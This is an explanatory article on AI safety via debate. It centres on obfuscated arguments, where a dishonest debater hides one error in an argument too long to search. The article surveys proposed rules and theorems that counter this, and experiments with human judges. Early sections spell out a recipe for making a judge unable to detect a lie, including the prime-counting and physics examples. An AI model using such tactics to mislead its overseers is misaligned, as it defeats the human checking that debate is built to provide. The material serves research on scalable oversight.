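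For example, suppose both debaters know that there are 78,498 primes below a million, but can count primes exactly only within ranges of about 1,000 consecutive numbers. The dishonest debater claims that there are 78,506, eight too many. It estimates the count for each half of the range, then adds the same amount to each estimate so that they sum to 78,506. Both counts are now about four too high on average. The honest debater's estimates are too rough to detect this, so it picks a half at random, and the dishonest debater repeats the trick on that half.

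After ten rounds, the range is short enough to count the primes in it. If the eight extra primes ended up in eight different ranges out of 1,024, the honest debater has a 1 in 128 chance of having reached one of them. Each random choice excludes about half of the remaining errors, so the honest debater will probably not find an error if the number of rounds is much larger than log₂ of the number of errors (here, log₂ 8 = 3).

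### Examples from physics

In the debate about the two water pipes, Barnes even knew that a sound argument for the dishonest answer would have to rely on friction or other energy losses. Since perpetual motion is impossible, nothing else could make the water squirt further from one pipe.

The dishonest argument used Bernoulli's principle, which applies only without such losses, to conclude that the pressure was higher in one pipe and would push the water further. Barnes had a reason to reject any argument of this type, but she could not say which step was wrong.

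The honest side might have won this debate anyway, since the point about perpetual motion is simple and persuasive. But Barnes and colleagues did not want to rely on that, because the judge would have had to compare the overall strength of two arguments, and they doubted this would work in subjects the judge does not understand. They wanted the outcome of a debate to depend on one very small claim.

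By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano thought they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. They published three, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each is a tree of questions with a dishonest answer to each one. In a sound argument, the answers on each branch would together imply the answer above them. The flaw in these arguments may be a bad answer or a step that does not follow. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find it except checking every question, and at the early forks it was unclear which half of the tree contained it.

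The honest trees they drew for comparison were also large, with around 30 claims when less than half of the argument was written out. One tree needed more than 20 claims before any branch reached something a judge could decide. At the ends of the branches, the two debaters' probabilities differed by at most about four percentage points, so the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favor the honest side.

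Debaters can use the same tactic in free text. It is harder to tell how much the tactic helps them there, because free text also makes it easy to evade questions.

### Why the judge cannot tell the difference

In one hypothetical debate, Alice presents a long argument for a false conclusion. Bob knows the conclusion is false but can't find the mistake, so he says that every step has a small chance of being wrong. In another, Alice presents a long argument for a true conclusion, and every step is correct, but Bob lies and says the same thing.

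The judge sees a complicated argument that one debater trusts and the other says contains an error somewhere. Every step of an honest argument is correct, but so are almost all the steps of an obfuscated one, so checking a step will rarely tell the judge which kind it is.

Suppose each argument has 1,024 steps and the obfuscated one contains a single error. If the judge checks 20 steps of the obfuscated argument at random, there is a 98% chance of missing the error. A judge who started out undecided and found no error should be about 50.5% confident that Alice is honest.

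Asking the debaters for probabilities does not help much either. Suppose Alice gives a step a 99.99% chance of being correct and Bob gives it 1,023 in 1,024, or about 99.90%. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, Alice scores better if the judge is more than about 99.96% sure of the step, and otherwise Bob does. A judge who is 99% sure of every step would side with Bob in both debates. To get both right, the judge would need to be nearly certain of correct steps and very slightly less certain of steps in an obfuscated argument, even though both kinds of step look equally good.

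The honest Alice could still win by showing that Bob would have found a mistake if there were one. If a proof uses only school algebra and a mathematician has looked for an error for a week without success, there probably isn't one. But Alice may not be able to show that Bob would have found a mistake. He might have missed one, or she might not know how good he is at finding them. Or she might know from long experience that he would have found one, but have no argument for this that the judge could check.

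The judge therefore needs a rule for arguments that nobody has refuted. Under the 2019 rules, an argument counted as correct if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it, so a dishonest debater could win by making the argument too big to search. The opposite rule would reject any argument that might be obfuscated. Barnes pointed out in her discussion with Brown-Cohen and Irving that this would stop the lies but would also reject honest arguments that are just as long. In proof-system terms, the judge would keep soundness (false conclusions lose) and give up completeness (true conclusions can win).

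The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a compromise in which a debate can end undecided if neither side makes a complete and convincing case, so the judge does not have to endorse an obfuscated argument. But a debate may also end undecided when the honest argument is long, and a dishonest debater who expects to lose would gain from confusing the judge until the debate is left undecided.

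### Proposed ways out

One commenter on the 2020 post suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. The team replied that this was the obvious next step, but that the reasons for suspicion may be hard to defend. An expert who has solved many physics problems may feel that one way of setting up a problem will get messy and another will be cleaner. That feeling may be reliable, but a layperson cannot check it, and the expert may not be able to break it into smaller claims. An obfuscated argument can succeed even if every expert finds it suspicious, as long as none of them can explain why to the judge.

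The judge could also look for signs that a debater's argument is not the real reason for its belief, but an honest debater may show those signs too. A dishonest debater who follows the recipe picks subclaims because they are useful, not because they led it to its answer. Barnes and Christiano note that people take shortcuts based on intuition, and in a debate they must either justify each shortcut or replace it with a longer argument the judge can follow. A chess master who rejects a move at a glance might need dozens of variations to prove to a beginner that it loses, and the beginner would be wrong to reject that proof because the master had not worked through it first.

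Another commenter proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments in advance, in language the judge understands, then quote from each other's. The honest debater could point to an unsupported sentence, and the opponent would have to quote the support for it. The reply was that this works and is close to how debates might run in practice, but that, like the opening speeches in policy debate, it only covers arguments short enough to write out.

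Giving one debater more computing power may expose weaker forms of obfuscation. A comment on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers requests such as "find me the best X", where a debater offers the best answer it has found so far, knowing that more work might find a better one. An opponent with more computing power can often win. One could therefore run the debate twice, giving the extra power to a different side each time, and see whether the result changes. This does not work for factoring, because partial progress reveals almost nothing and a debater who searches twice as long is still very unlikely to find a factor.

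All these proposals concern debaters with similar abilities. A commenter asked Brown-Cohen and Irving what happens if the dishonest debater knows where the flaw is and the honest one does not. Irving replied that their work assumes both debaters can draw on the same knowledge and shortcuts, as two copies of one model could. A much stronger debater would probably find arguments that a weaker one cannot answer.

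### What limited debaters can establish

Barnes and Christiano describe the consequence in terms of a complexity class called MA, named after Merlin and Arthur. Merlin is a powerful adviser who may lie. He gives Arthur a single written proof, and Arthur has a polynomial amount of time to check it and can use random numbers, for example to choose which parts to examine. A yes-or-no problem is in MA if two things are true:

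- When the right answer is "yes", there is a proof that Arthur will accept with high probability.
- When the right answer is "no", Arthur will reject any proof with high probability.

Barnes and Christiano argue that if the debaters run in polynomial time, people can trust only conclusions in MA. That would remove most of debate's advantage over a written proof. If the debaters had unlimited computation, a short debate could settle any problem in PSPACE, or NEXP with cross-examination, because they could find the one bad step in an enormous argument. If the debaters cannot find that step, somebody has to search for it. A developer who has the resources for that search could have each debater write out its entire argument, and could train a model to check every step as a person would.

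Debate could still verify arguments too long for any person to read. But unless the debaters can find flaws more efficiently than by searching, the arguments must be small compared with the computing power available in training, or their conclusions must hold despite a few errors. If the conclusion of a 1,024-step argument is wrong only when at least 100 steps are wrong, about 30 random checks give a 95% chance of finding an error, compared with about 3,070 checks if a single wrong step can make the conclusion wrong.

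*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* shows how this affects a model that has learned shortcuts. Suppose a model can solve a problem in 1,000 steps, but explaining any one of them to a person takes another 1,000, so a full explanation takes a million. In a recursive debate, the model writes out its 1,000 steps, the opponent disputes one, and the model explains only that one, for a total of 2,000. If the opponent knows that one of the original steps is wrong but not which, the model may have to explain them all, which again takes a million steps.

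Human experts are in a similar position. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90% confident about far more things than they could prove to a layperson with that confidence in a reasonable amount of time. For example, an experienced birdwatcher may recognise a hawk from the way it flies. The birdwatcher trusts this judgement because similar ones have been right hundreds of times, but no chain of simple steps leads from the wingbeats to the species.

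The researchers expected the same gap to matter for many important decisions that AI systems might make. If so, developers would need either to identify a class of arguments in which debaters reliably find flaws, or to have some other reason to trust what a model has learned from data. They were studying the second option through a method called learning the prior, which tries to make a model's generalisations trustworthy without a debate about each case.

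The problem also affects iterated amplification, another proposal for scalable oversight, in which a model learns to answer hard questions by breaking them into easier ones and combining the answers. If the breakdown includes questions that the model cannot answer, the result may be wrong. In the comments on their post, the team said that you cannot always tell such a breakdown from a good one without going through the whole tree of questions.

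*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe to use. The argument relies on debates giving nearly the same answers as people would reach by working through every branch. The paper identifies obfuscated arguments as the main way this could fail.

### How common the problem is

The 2020 finding rests on constructed examples. Barnes and Christiano wrote that dishonest debaters could "frequently" create these situations, but they did not report how many attempts succeeded or how long anybody spent looking for the errors. The people who judged the flaws hard to find belonged to the same project as those who built the arguments. A commenter asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws and was told that the team had not tested this systematically. The examples show that the tactic can work on tricky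 physics problems, but they provide little evidence of how often it would work elsewhere.

The recipe may also be less general than it seems. To hide an error, a debater has to spread doubt over many subclaims so that none looks suspicious. That is easy with ranges of numbers, since nobody knows which range contains a factor. A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* thought it might often be difficult in other subjects. For example, a debater defending a false translation has to make it fit everything else written in the language, and might soon run into a contradiction. This could happen even if the model learned to translate without ever seeing a translation, which seems a hard case for debate because the model may have no argument for its translations that a person could follow.

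By 2025, Barnes considered it "definitely plausible" that the recipe does not work for arbitrary claims, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is structured. She also thought the honest side in her experiments might have used the wrong tactics, and could perhaps have built arguments from several independent lines of evidence so that one mistake would not have mattered. In the pipe debate, for example, a second reason to expect equal distances would have made the honest case less dependent on the point about perpetual motion. She still regarded the problem as unsolved, and said the rules proposed by Brown-Cohen and Irving did not resolve the examples in the original post.

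Later experiments have not settled the matter. Irving said in the same discussion that experiments since 2020 had been too underpowered to detect the problem. Guan and Hou (2026) write in *When Debate Fails* that none of the earlier language-model debates they review addressed obfuscation. In experiments that use a hidden story, a dishonest debater has little chance to build a long argument with a hidden error, because one quotation can refute it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that debate is most useful when the space of possible outputs is large and complex, which makes it hard to choose suitable tasks for experiments.

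Jacob Pfau, another participant in the 2025 discussion, suggested a test of how often honest debaters can find arguments that survive small errors. The debaters see a textbook's proof of a theorem and argue about whether it uses a particular second theorem, while the judge cannot see the proof. The dishonest debater can present another correct proof, so checking its steps will not reveal the lie. The honest debater has to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear, and it is unclear what would count as independent evidence of those qualities.

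Barnes wanted such experiments to use well-trained judges who study each debate closely, and to test whether the judges reach the right answer almost every time. An experiment designed to detect a small average advantage over a baseline needs many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. An argument with an error ten levels down would probably never come up in such debates.

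## Debate rules designed to defeat obfuscated arguments

Theorists have proved that certain debate rules stop a dishonest debater from winning with an error that nobody can find. They do this by restricting what debaters may argue, which also excludes some honest arguments.

### Writing out the whole argument

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed doubly-efficient debate, named for its limits on how much work the honest debater and the judge have to do. In the simplest version, Alice defends an answer and Bob disputes it:

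1. Alice writes out her entire argument, in steps that a person could judge one at a time.
2. Bob points to a step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step. Alice wins if it is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

An obfuscated argument depends on subclaims that neither debater can evaluate. Under these rules, Alice can use only steps that a person could judge, and the proof assumes that both debaters can predict that person's verdicts. Bob can therefore find an error by going through the steps in order. In the tax return example, the accountant would have to attach enough evidence to each of the 4,000 receipts for the inspector to tell whether that receipt was genuine.

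The honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than the length of the argument, even if the opponent has unlimited computing power, and the number of human verdicts stays constant. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a model that drafts contracts, in which a misplaced comma can cost millions. To train it, a lawyer would only have to read the few sentences in dispute.

People often disagree about such steps, so the full version lets Alice predict what share of them would say yes. In one example, a model reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and has to leave out studies with clear flaws. Alice might predict that 75% of people would see a flaw in one study. If Bob objects, a sample of people answer the question, and Alice wins if the result is close enough to 75%.

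Small errors in these predictions can add up. If Alice shifts each of 1,000 predictions by a tenth of a percentage point, the final answer could change completely even though no single prediction looks wrong. The proof therefore covers only arguments in which changing every prediction by at most δ changes the probability of the final answer by at most *K*δ, and the number of verdicts grows with *K*². Even for *K* = 1, the published rules tolerate an error of less than 1/600 and require about 20 million verdicts to measure it. That number doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it can still be impractical. Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked a version with different constants in the proof assistant Lean.

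Writing everything out also takes a lot of work. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the example of a model that submits a large software change. The model would have to document how and why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer any reviewer's objection. If the model relies on learned shortcuts, this explanation could be far longer than the model's own working.

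One early idea for avoiding this drawback was to keep recursive debate but let Bob test whether Alice can answer her own subclaims. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes how this might work when Alice claims that a large number has no factors in any of several ranges. Bob multiplies two primes of his own choosing and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a given range. Bob knows the answer, so he can tell if she is bluffing.

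But a commenter pointed out that the copy could say "I don't know". Bob would then have to show that the two numbers are equally hard to factor, and the researchers did not know how to make that idea precise. For some problems based on cryptography, Bob could not produce a test question to which he knew the answer.

### Making the claimant correct the estimates

Prover-estimator debate, which the same researchers introduced in 2025, does not require Bob to find the error. Each round goes as follows:

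1. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true. His estimates can depend on whether earlier subclaims are true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too low, too high or about right.
4. That subclaim becomes the topic of the next round.

In the last round, the judge decides whether the subclaim is true. If Alice said that Bob's estimate was too low, she scores 1 minus his estimate when the subclaim is true and 0 minus his estimate when it is false. If she said it was too high, these scores change sign. If she said it was about right, she scores 0. Earlier rounds are scored the same way, except that Bob's estimate for a claim is compared with the value implied by his estimates for its subclaims. Bob's score is the negative of Alice's.

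Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims that must all be true. Exactly one is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says his estimate is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing. Saying it is too high does no better. In an ordinary recursive debate, Bob would have to guess which subclaim was false, and Alice would survive that round 90% of the time.

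Now suppose all ten subclaims are true and Alice knows it. If Bob still gives each one a 90% probability, she can say his estimate is too low and gain 0.1 on each subclaim.

Bob also has to keep his estimates consistent. If each of the ten subclaims independently has a 90% chance of being true, there is a 35% chance that all ten are true, but Bob says the main claim is false. He can avoid the contradiction by making each estimate depend on whether the earlier subclaims are true. If the first nine are true, for instance, the tenth must be false.

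*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* compares Bob to someone reviewing code. A reviewer may be unable to find the bug in a long program, but can often tell where bugs are likely and ask the programmer for tests of those parts. If the programmer cannot provide them, the reviewer does not have to accept the code.

### Arguments that depend on small errors

Bob can exploit an honest argument that has many essential parts. Suppose Alice makes 1,000 true subclaims, and her conclusion holds only if all of them are true. Bob can claim that exactly one is false and assign each a 99.9% chance of being true. He is completely wrong about the conclusion, but Alice can gain only 0.001 by correcting any one estimate.

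The sensitivity of an argument, written ρ, measures how much such errors can grow. If Bob's estimate for each subclaim is off by at most ε, the resulting estimate for the conclusion is off by at most ρε. In this example, ρ is 1,000. If only a majority of the 1,000 subclaims had to be true, ρ would be about 2. An argument is stable if its sensitivity is low.

A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected an error in the original theorem. The original definition of stability limited the error in Bob's estimates of how likely a subclaim is given the answers to earlier ones. The corrected proof limits the error in his overall probability for each subclaim, because an honest Alice wins by finding the subclaim for which that probability is furthest from the truth.

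Suppose three subclaims are true, and any two of them are enough to establish the conclusion. If Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false, independently of the others, the conclusion has a 2.8% chance of failing. He could instead give a 15% chance that exactly two of the three are false, with each pair equally likely. Each subclaim still has a 10% chance of being false overall, but the conclusion now has a 15% chance of failing. Bob's estimates also now imply that if the first subclaim is false, the second has a 50% chance of being false. The original definition left out this strategy because that conditional estimate was too far from the truth to count as a small error.

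The correction changes which arguments count as stable. The original theorem required Bob's errors to shrink by at least half from one level of the argument to the next. By the corrected measure, they can never be sure to shrink, because ρ is at least 1 for any argument that could fail. For a debate with *d* levels below the main claim, the corrected proof gives two guarantees:

- **Completeness:** if Alice tells the truth, her argument is stable and she can answer every subclaim, she earns at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average, whatever Bob does.
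- **Soundness:** for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who limits her average reward to about 1/ρ^(*d*+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly.

Soundness does not depend on stability, so a dishonest Alice gains nothing by making her argument less stable. But the reward for being right can be only slightly higher than the reward for being wrong. With ρ = 4 and three levels, a model that is always right earns about 0.004 more per debate than one that is always wrong, while the last verdict alone can change the score by almost 1. It would take many debates to detect the difference in training.

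The proof also does not show how to train Bob. It adjusts his estimates until Alice cannot tell them from the true answers, and each adjustment uses the true answers, which take too much computing to find. This shows that a suitable Bob exists and needs only a limited amount of computing, but training might not find him. The limit grows exponentially with the number of subclaims, because Bob needs a probability for every combination of answers. Ten subclaims have 1,024 combinations, and 99 have more than 10²⁹.

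The researchers suggest making arguments more stable by supporting each point with several pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote. If three independent pieces are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. If all three repeat the same source, the figure stays at 90%. The debate rules provide no way to check whether the evidence is independent, so a judge who relies on this method must find another way to check. Voting also does not help when a conclusion depends on ten different points all being true, since one false point still overturns it.

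In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary of the work, Barnes noted that a proof in which every step must be correct would not be stable.

### Letting the challenger reject a delicate argument

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published simpler rules that cover the same kinds of problem:

1. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Her answers must lead to her conclusion under a rule that everybody accepted beforehand, such as a majority vote.
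2. Bob calculates the sensitivity of her argument. If it is above an agreed limit, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random as the next topic. The calculation in step 2 also tells him how likely he should be to pick each one.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge decides whether Alice's answer to the last subclaim is right.

The paper's example is a claim that holds if a majority of 99 published papers support it. If the claim is false, Alice must misdescribe more papers as she cites more of them, which makes Bob more likely to pick a misdescribed one.

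The chances multiply if Alice has to defend her description of each paper with another argument of the same form:

| Papers that Alice says support the claim | Fewest she must have misdescribed | Bob's chance of picking one | Bob's chance over three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | At least 1 in 2 | At least 1 in 8 |
| 66 | 17 | At least 1 in 4 | At least 1 in 64 |
| 55 | 6 | At least 1 in 10 | At least 1 in 1,000 |
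| 50 | 1 | At least 1 in 50 | At least 1 in 125,000 |

Bob can repeat the debate with new random choices. To have a 95% chance of catching Alice at least once, he needs about 190 debates if she always cites 66 papers, and about 374,000 if she always cites 50. For comparison, the complete argument would contain 99³ = 970,299 final subclaims.

Limiting sensitivity would not be enough if debates could go on indefinitely. Barnes and Christiano's method for hiding an error splits every claim in two, so each split has a sensitivity of only 2, but after ten levels the chance of reaching the false claim is 1 in 1,024. Li and colleagues therefore also fix the number of rounds. With a sensitivity limit of 4 and three rounds, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim. These rules also prevent an honest Alice from using a 1,024-step argument in which every step has to be true.

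Bob only needs to know how Alice's conclusion depends on her answers, not which of them are wrong. The guarantee therefore holds even if Alice knows where the error is and Bob does not, a case that Irving said the prover-estimator rules could not handle. However, Bob works much like an auditor who draws files at random, so even if he knows which paper Alice misdescribed, the rules make no use of that knowledge.

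### A stronger equilibrium

In prover-estimator debate, Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's. This is called a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other works out the best response. In training, Bob would have to adapt every time Alice changed, so *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* recommends updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

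Li and colleagues proved that under their rules, honesty is a dominant strategy for both sides. If Alice's claim is true and she has a suitable argument for it, she wins by answering honestly, whatever Bob does. If the claim is false, Bob has the promised chance of catching her by following the prescribed procedure, whatever she does. Each debater can therefore learn honest play without predicting the opponent, which should make training more stable.

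The newer guarantee also applies to every question, while the older one holds only on average over a set of questions. A model that answers 99% of questions correctly might still be wrong about the 1% that matter most, such as whether code contains a deliberate security hole.

### Why better rules may not help much

The lower bound on human verdicts for claims that split in two at every level is a special case of a more general result by Li and colleagues. If even the best argument for a claim has a sensitivity of at least ρ at each of *d* levels, a procedure that is right at least 95% of the time needs at least 0.9ρ^*d* human verdicts, or 58 for ρ = 4 and three levels. Their own rules need more, but the number grows with ρ^*d* in the same way, so rules that can get only verdicts from people cannot improve much on theirs.

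This limit applies even if the judge can see the whole argument and has help from an honest Bob. But it assumes that the final questions are all different, because one verdict would answer them all if they were the same question.

A better procedure would need to use information about how human verdicts relate to each other. Some of the most powerful results about checking computations rely on having the program's code, and nobody has the code for human judgement. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) extends such results to computations that use human verdicts, and removes the second debater. Its method requires either that errors in a small share of the verdicts not change the conclusion or that the verdicts follow a certain algebraic pattern. The first condition is a special case of low sensitivity. For example, if errors in any 10% of the verdicts cannot change the conclusion,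 ρ is at most about 10.

### Honest mistakes

The guarantee for an honest Alice holds only if she gets every subclaim right. Suppose 63 of the 99 papers support her claim, but she says that 66 do because she misread three. Her claim is still true, but Bob has about a 5% chance of picking one of the three papers. If he does, he has at least a 1 in 16 chance of exposing the mistake over two more levels. If he repeats the debate 190 times, Alice has at least a 40% chance of losing at least once.

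Judges also make mistakes. If a judge rejects 1% of the correct final answers, an honest Alice who makes no mistakes will lose about two of the 190 debates, and a dishonest Alice who is caught 1 time in 64 will lose about five. A single loss is then weak evidence of dishonesty, and telling the two apart takes many more debates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed judges who are wrong about some questions as an open problem in 2023, and the later proofs also assume that the final verdict is correct.

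### Which true arguments to give up

Li and colleagues consider their restriction natural, arguing that people should be suspicious of a conclusion that rests on many uncertain judgements and would change if any one of them were wrong. When scientists combine the results of many studies, they already test for this by leaving out one study at a time to see whether the conclusion changes.

This is reasonable for questions where evidence accumulates, such as whether caffeine helps students learn, but harder to accept when every part matters. A contract with 200 clauses is safe to sign only if all 200 are acceptable, so its sensitivity is 200. If one clause is bad and Bob picks clauses at random, he would need about 600 debates for a 95% chance of finding it. A lawyer could read the whole contract in less time. Writing the argument out works better here, provided Bob can recognise the bad clause.

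Mathematical proofs are also delicate, but they need debate less than contracts do, because software can check every step of a formal proof. The restriction does more harm in areas such as security reviews, where one overlooked weakness can make the conclusion wrong and some steps still need human judgement.

The three-level argument about papers illustrates the trade-off. Under doubly-efficient debate, Alice would have to write out all 970,299 final subclaims and Bob would have to check them, but the judge would decide only one. Under Li and colleagues' rules, Alice would write about 56,000 subclaims over 190 debates, and the judge would decide up to 190. The second option takes much less computing but more human work, and it can be used only if the argument has more evidence than it needs at every level.

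### A first test with trained models

Guan and Hou were the first to train language models to play prover-estimator debate. They used Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters to debate reading comprehension questions about passages of several thousand words, and larger commercial models judged the debates. Guan and Hou trained the estimator to match its probabilities to the judge's verdicts, and updated the prover with reinforcement learning after every five estimator updates.

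Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. In the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%. The prover behaved almost exactly as it had before training, and its average reward was mostly negative. The larger models did not do noticeably better, although the largest ran for four days.

A sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model suggests why. The subclaims drifted away from the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level even though it had access to the passage. If subclaims are irrelevant, even a perfect estimator's probabilities don't help in judging the main claim. The judge's verdicts were also noisy, which made the rewards a poor guide for the prover.

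Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what the models can learn in training, and argue that the models' small size does not fully explain it. Their experiments are too limited to establish this. A prover that barely changes has not responded to the incentives, so the results are little evidence of where those incentives would lead. Such a small change is also hard to reconcile with their claim, in the summary, that the agents learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator.

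The experiment also did not test whether the rules defeat obfuscated arguments. The debates were too shallow to hide an error well, and Guan and Hou did not measure obfuscation. The estimator learned from verdicts on individual subclaims, including ones a real judge might be unable to evaluate. Guan and Hou say their results do not refute the theory. They recommend making the judge reliable first, then training the estimator alone on clear subclaims, and adding hidden errors only once both sides can learn the game.

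### Whether the proofs cover ambiguous claims

All these proofs assume that the judge has a fixed yes-or-no answer to every question, which is not so when a claim is ambiguous.

Suppose the estate agent claims that a buyer needs no car, and supports this with two subclaims: the flat is five minutes from the station, and a buyer whose flat is five minutes from the station needs no car. If the judge takes "five minutes" to mean by car in the first subclaim and on foot in the second, both are true. Under Li and colleagues' rules, the argument has a sensitivity of only 2, so Bob should have a one in two chance of exposing a false conclusion. But he has no chance, because the judge will accept whichever subclaim he picks.

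The theorem is still correct, because it assumes that the conclusion is true if the subclaims are, and that assumption fails in this example. The rules require people to check that Alice has broken down her claim properly, so a careful judge might notice the problem at that stage. But if the judge sees nothing wrong with the agent's argument, the rest of the procedure offers no protection.

Allowing for disagreement among judges does not solve this. Suppose half of people take "five minutes" to mean a five-minute walk and half take it to mean a five-minute drive. Nobody who sticks to one meaning can accept both of the agent's subclaims. But doubly-efficient debate treats each verdict as an independent draw, so each subclaim has a 50% chance of being accepted, and the chance that both are accepted is 25%. Bob has no grounds to object because the prediction for each subclaim is accurate.

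Ambiguity can also undermine an argument that extra evidence would otherwise make stable. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers "support" a claim about a drug. If a paper supports the claim by finding a benefit in any group of patients, 66 do. If it must find a benefit among patients as a whole, only 40 do, which is less than a majority. Bob can't catch Alice lying about any of the 66 papers, because the judge will agree that each one supports the claim in the weaker sense. A majority vote protects against separate mistakes about individual papers, but the ambiguity in "support" affects how every paper is counted.

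A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary raised a similar problem with bias, asking what would happen if people always rated negative-sounding claims as improbable. Irving replied that debate is a faster way to reach the answer people would get by working through every branch of an argument. If people's judgements would make that answer wrong, debate may give the same wrong answer.

Cross-examination could help clarify what Alice means by "support". Before picking a paper, Bob could ask copies of Alice what a paper must find to count as support, and her answer would then apply to all 66 papers. Prover-estimator debate already has a similar step in its last round, where Alice answers without seeing the rest of the debate. This stops her from changing an answer to suit the argument, but each answer is only a yes or a no, so it does not show how she interpreted the question.

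## What experiments with human debaters and judges found

Proofs about debate assume that the judge answers the last question correctly, so experiments are needed to measure how often people do. The OpenAI team that ran physics debates in 2019 and 2020 produced new rules but few numbers. Since 2022, other researchers have counted how often judges pick the right answer. Most of them tested whether hearing two sides helps, and one group also used a rule against exploiting ambiguous wording.

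### Short debates about stories

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues tested a very simple form of debate in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022). They took multiple-choice questions about science fiction stories of about 5,000 words and kept one right and one wrong answer to each. Fourteen experienced writers read the stories and argued for the answers assigned to them. Each argument could have up to 500 characters and included one to three quotations. Writers earned 10 cents each time a judge chose a right answer they had defended and 50 cents for a wrong one, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

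The judges were 194 people hired online. They had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers and could search the story during that time. For some questions they also saw the quotations, and for others they saw both the quotations and the arguments.

The quotations helped judges, but adding the arguments did not. On the roughly half of questions with the most tempting wrong answers, judges were right 68.0% of the time with only the story, 73.3% with the story and quotations, and 71.7% when they also had the arguments. In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 judges said they had decided to ignore the arguments. Judges were also about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose an answer for every ten extra words in its argument.

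The writers had worked independently, so none of them pointed out flaws in another's argument. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore hired writers to reply to the existing arguments. They tried out 32 judges, kept the 16 who did best and gave them up to five minutes for each judgement. These judges were right 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% with the arguments alone and 72.2% with the replies as well. The differences could be due to chance.

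Both results are weak evidence against debate. The judges could look for the answer in the story, so the debaters had little to tell them. The exchange also ended before anyone had to defend a reply, so a debater who changed the meaning of a claim in the second turn would never have to explain the change.

### Longer debates about a hidden story

Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge and let the debate continue for as long as the judge wanted. Their 19 participants included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. In each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of verified quotations. The judge could ask questions but lost a small part of their score for each extra round.

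The researchers ran the same experiment with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and consultants. Judges were right this often:

| Who argued | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% of 154 | 74% of 96 |
| GPT-4 | 78% of 87 | 80% of 76 |

If debate and consultancy between people worked equally well, a gap of at least ten points would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the researchers introduced consultancy about four months after they began collecting debates, and the group of participants had partly changed by then.

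Part of debate's advantage over consultancy came from how well people lie when nobody contradicts them. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 was so bad at deceiving judges that they were more accurate when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes later work in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. Debate's lead may therefore grow as models improve, even if debate gets no better.

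In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues also hid the story from the judges and verified the quotations, but used newer language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who answered without seeing the story or a debate.

The judge can't see the story, so the debaters have a lot to tell them. In 91% of the sessions that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge began with a probability between 45% and 55% for each answer, so almost any relevant fact was useful. The debates between people revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use an important piece of evidence, and in 25% the judge had stopped after a single round.

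Verified quotations can also settle what somebody meant. Suppose the estate agent's brochure, which the judge cannot see, says the flat is "five minutes' drive from the station". The honest debater can quote those words, and the agent can no longer claim to have meant a walk. A debate about icebergs, however, may have no text that defines "displacement". Michael and colleagues also reported that obfuscated arguments were not a significant problem in their debates, but noted that the OpenAI team had used trickier questions without a text to quote from.

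### Judges who already have an opinion

A judge has no reason to favor either answer to a question about an unfamiliar story. To test judges who do have views, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* used claims about COVID-19 and recruited some people with mainstream beliefs and others with skeptical ones. The AI debaters could cite scientific articles, but the judges could not look them up. Debate again did better than consultancy. The study also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI judges.

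*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) used less familiar subjects, about which people probably have weaker beliefs. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological developments, such as 3D-printed organs and images of black holes, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each. One pair consists of the true statement that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and the false statement that it funded research into them and then concluded that they were not viable.

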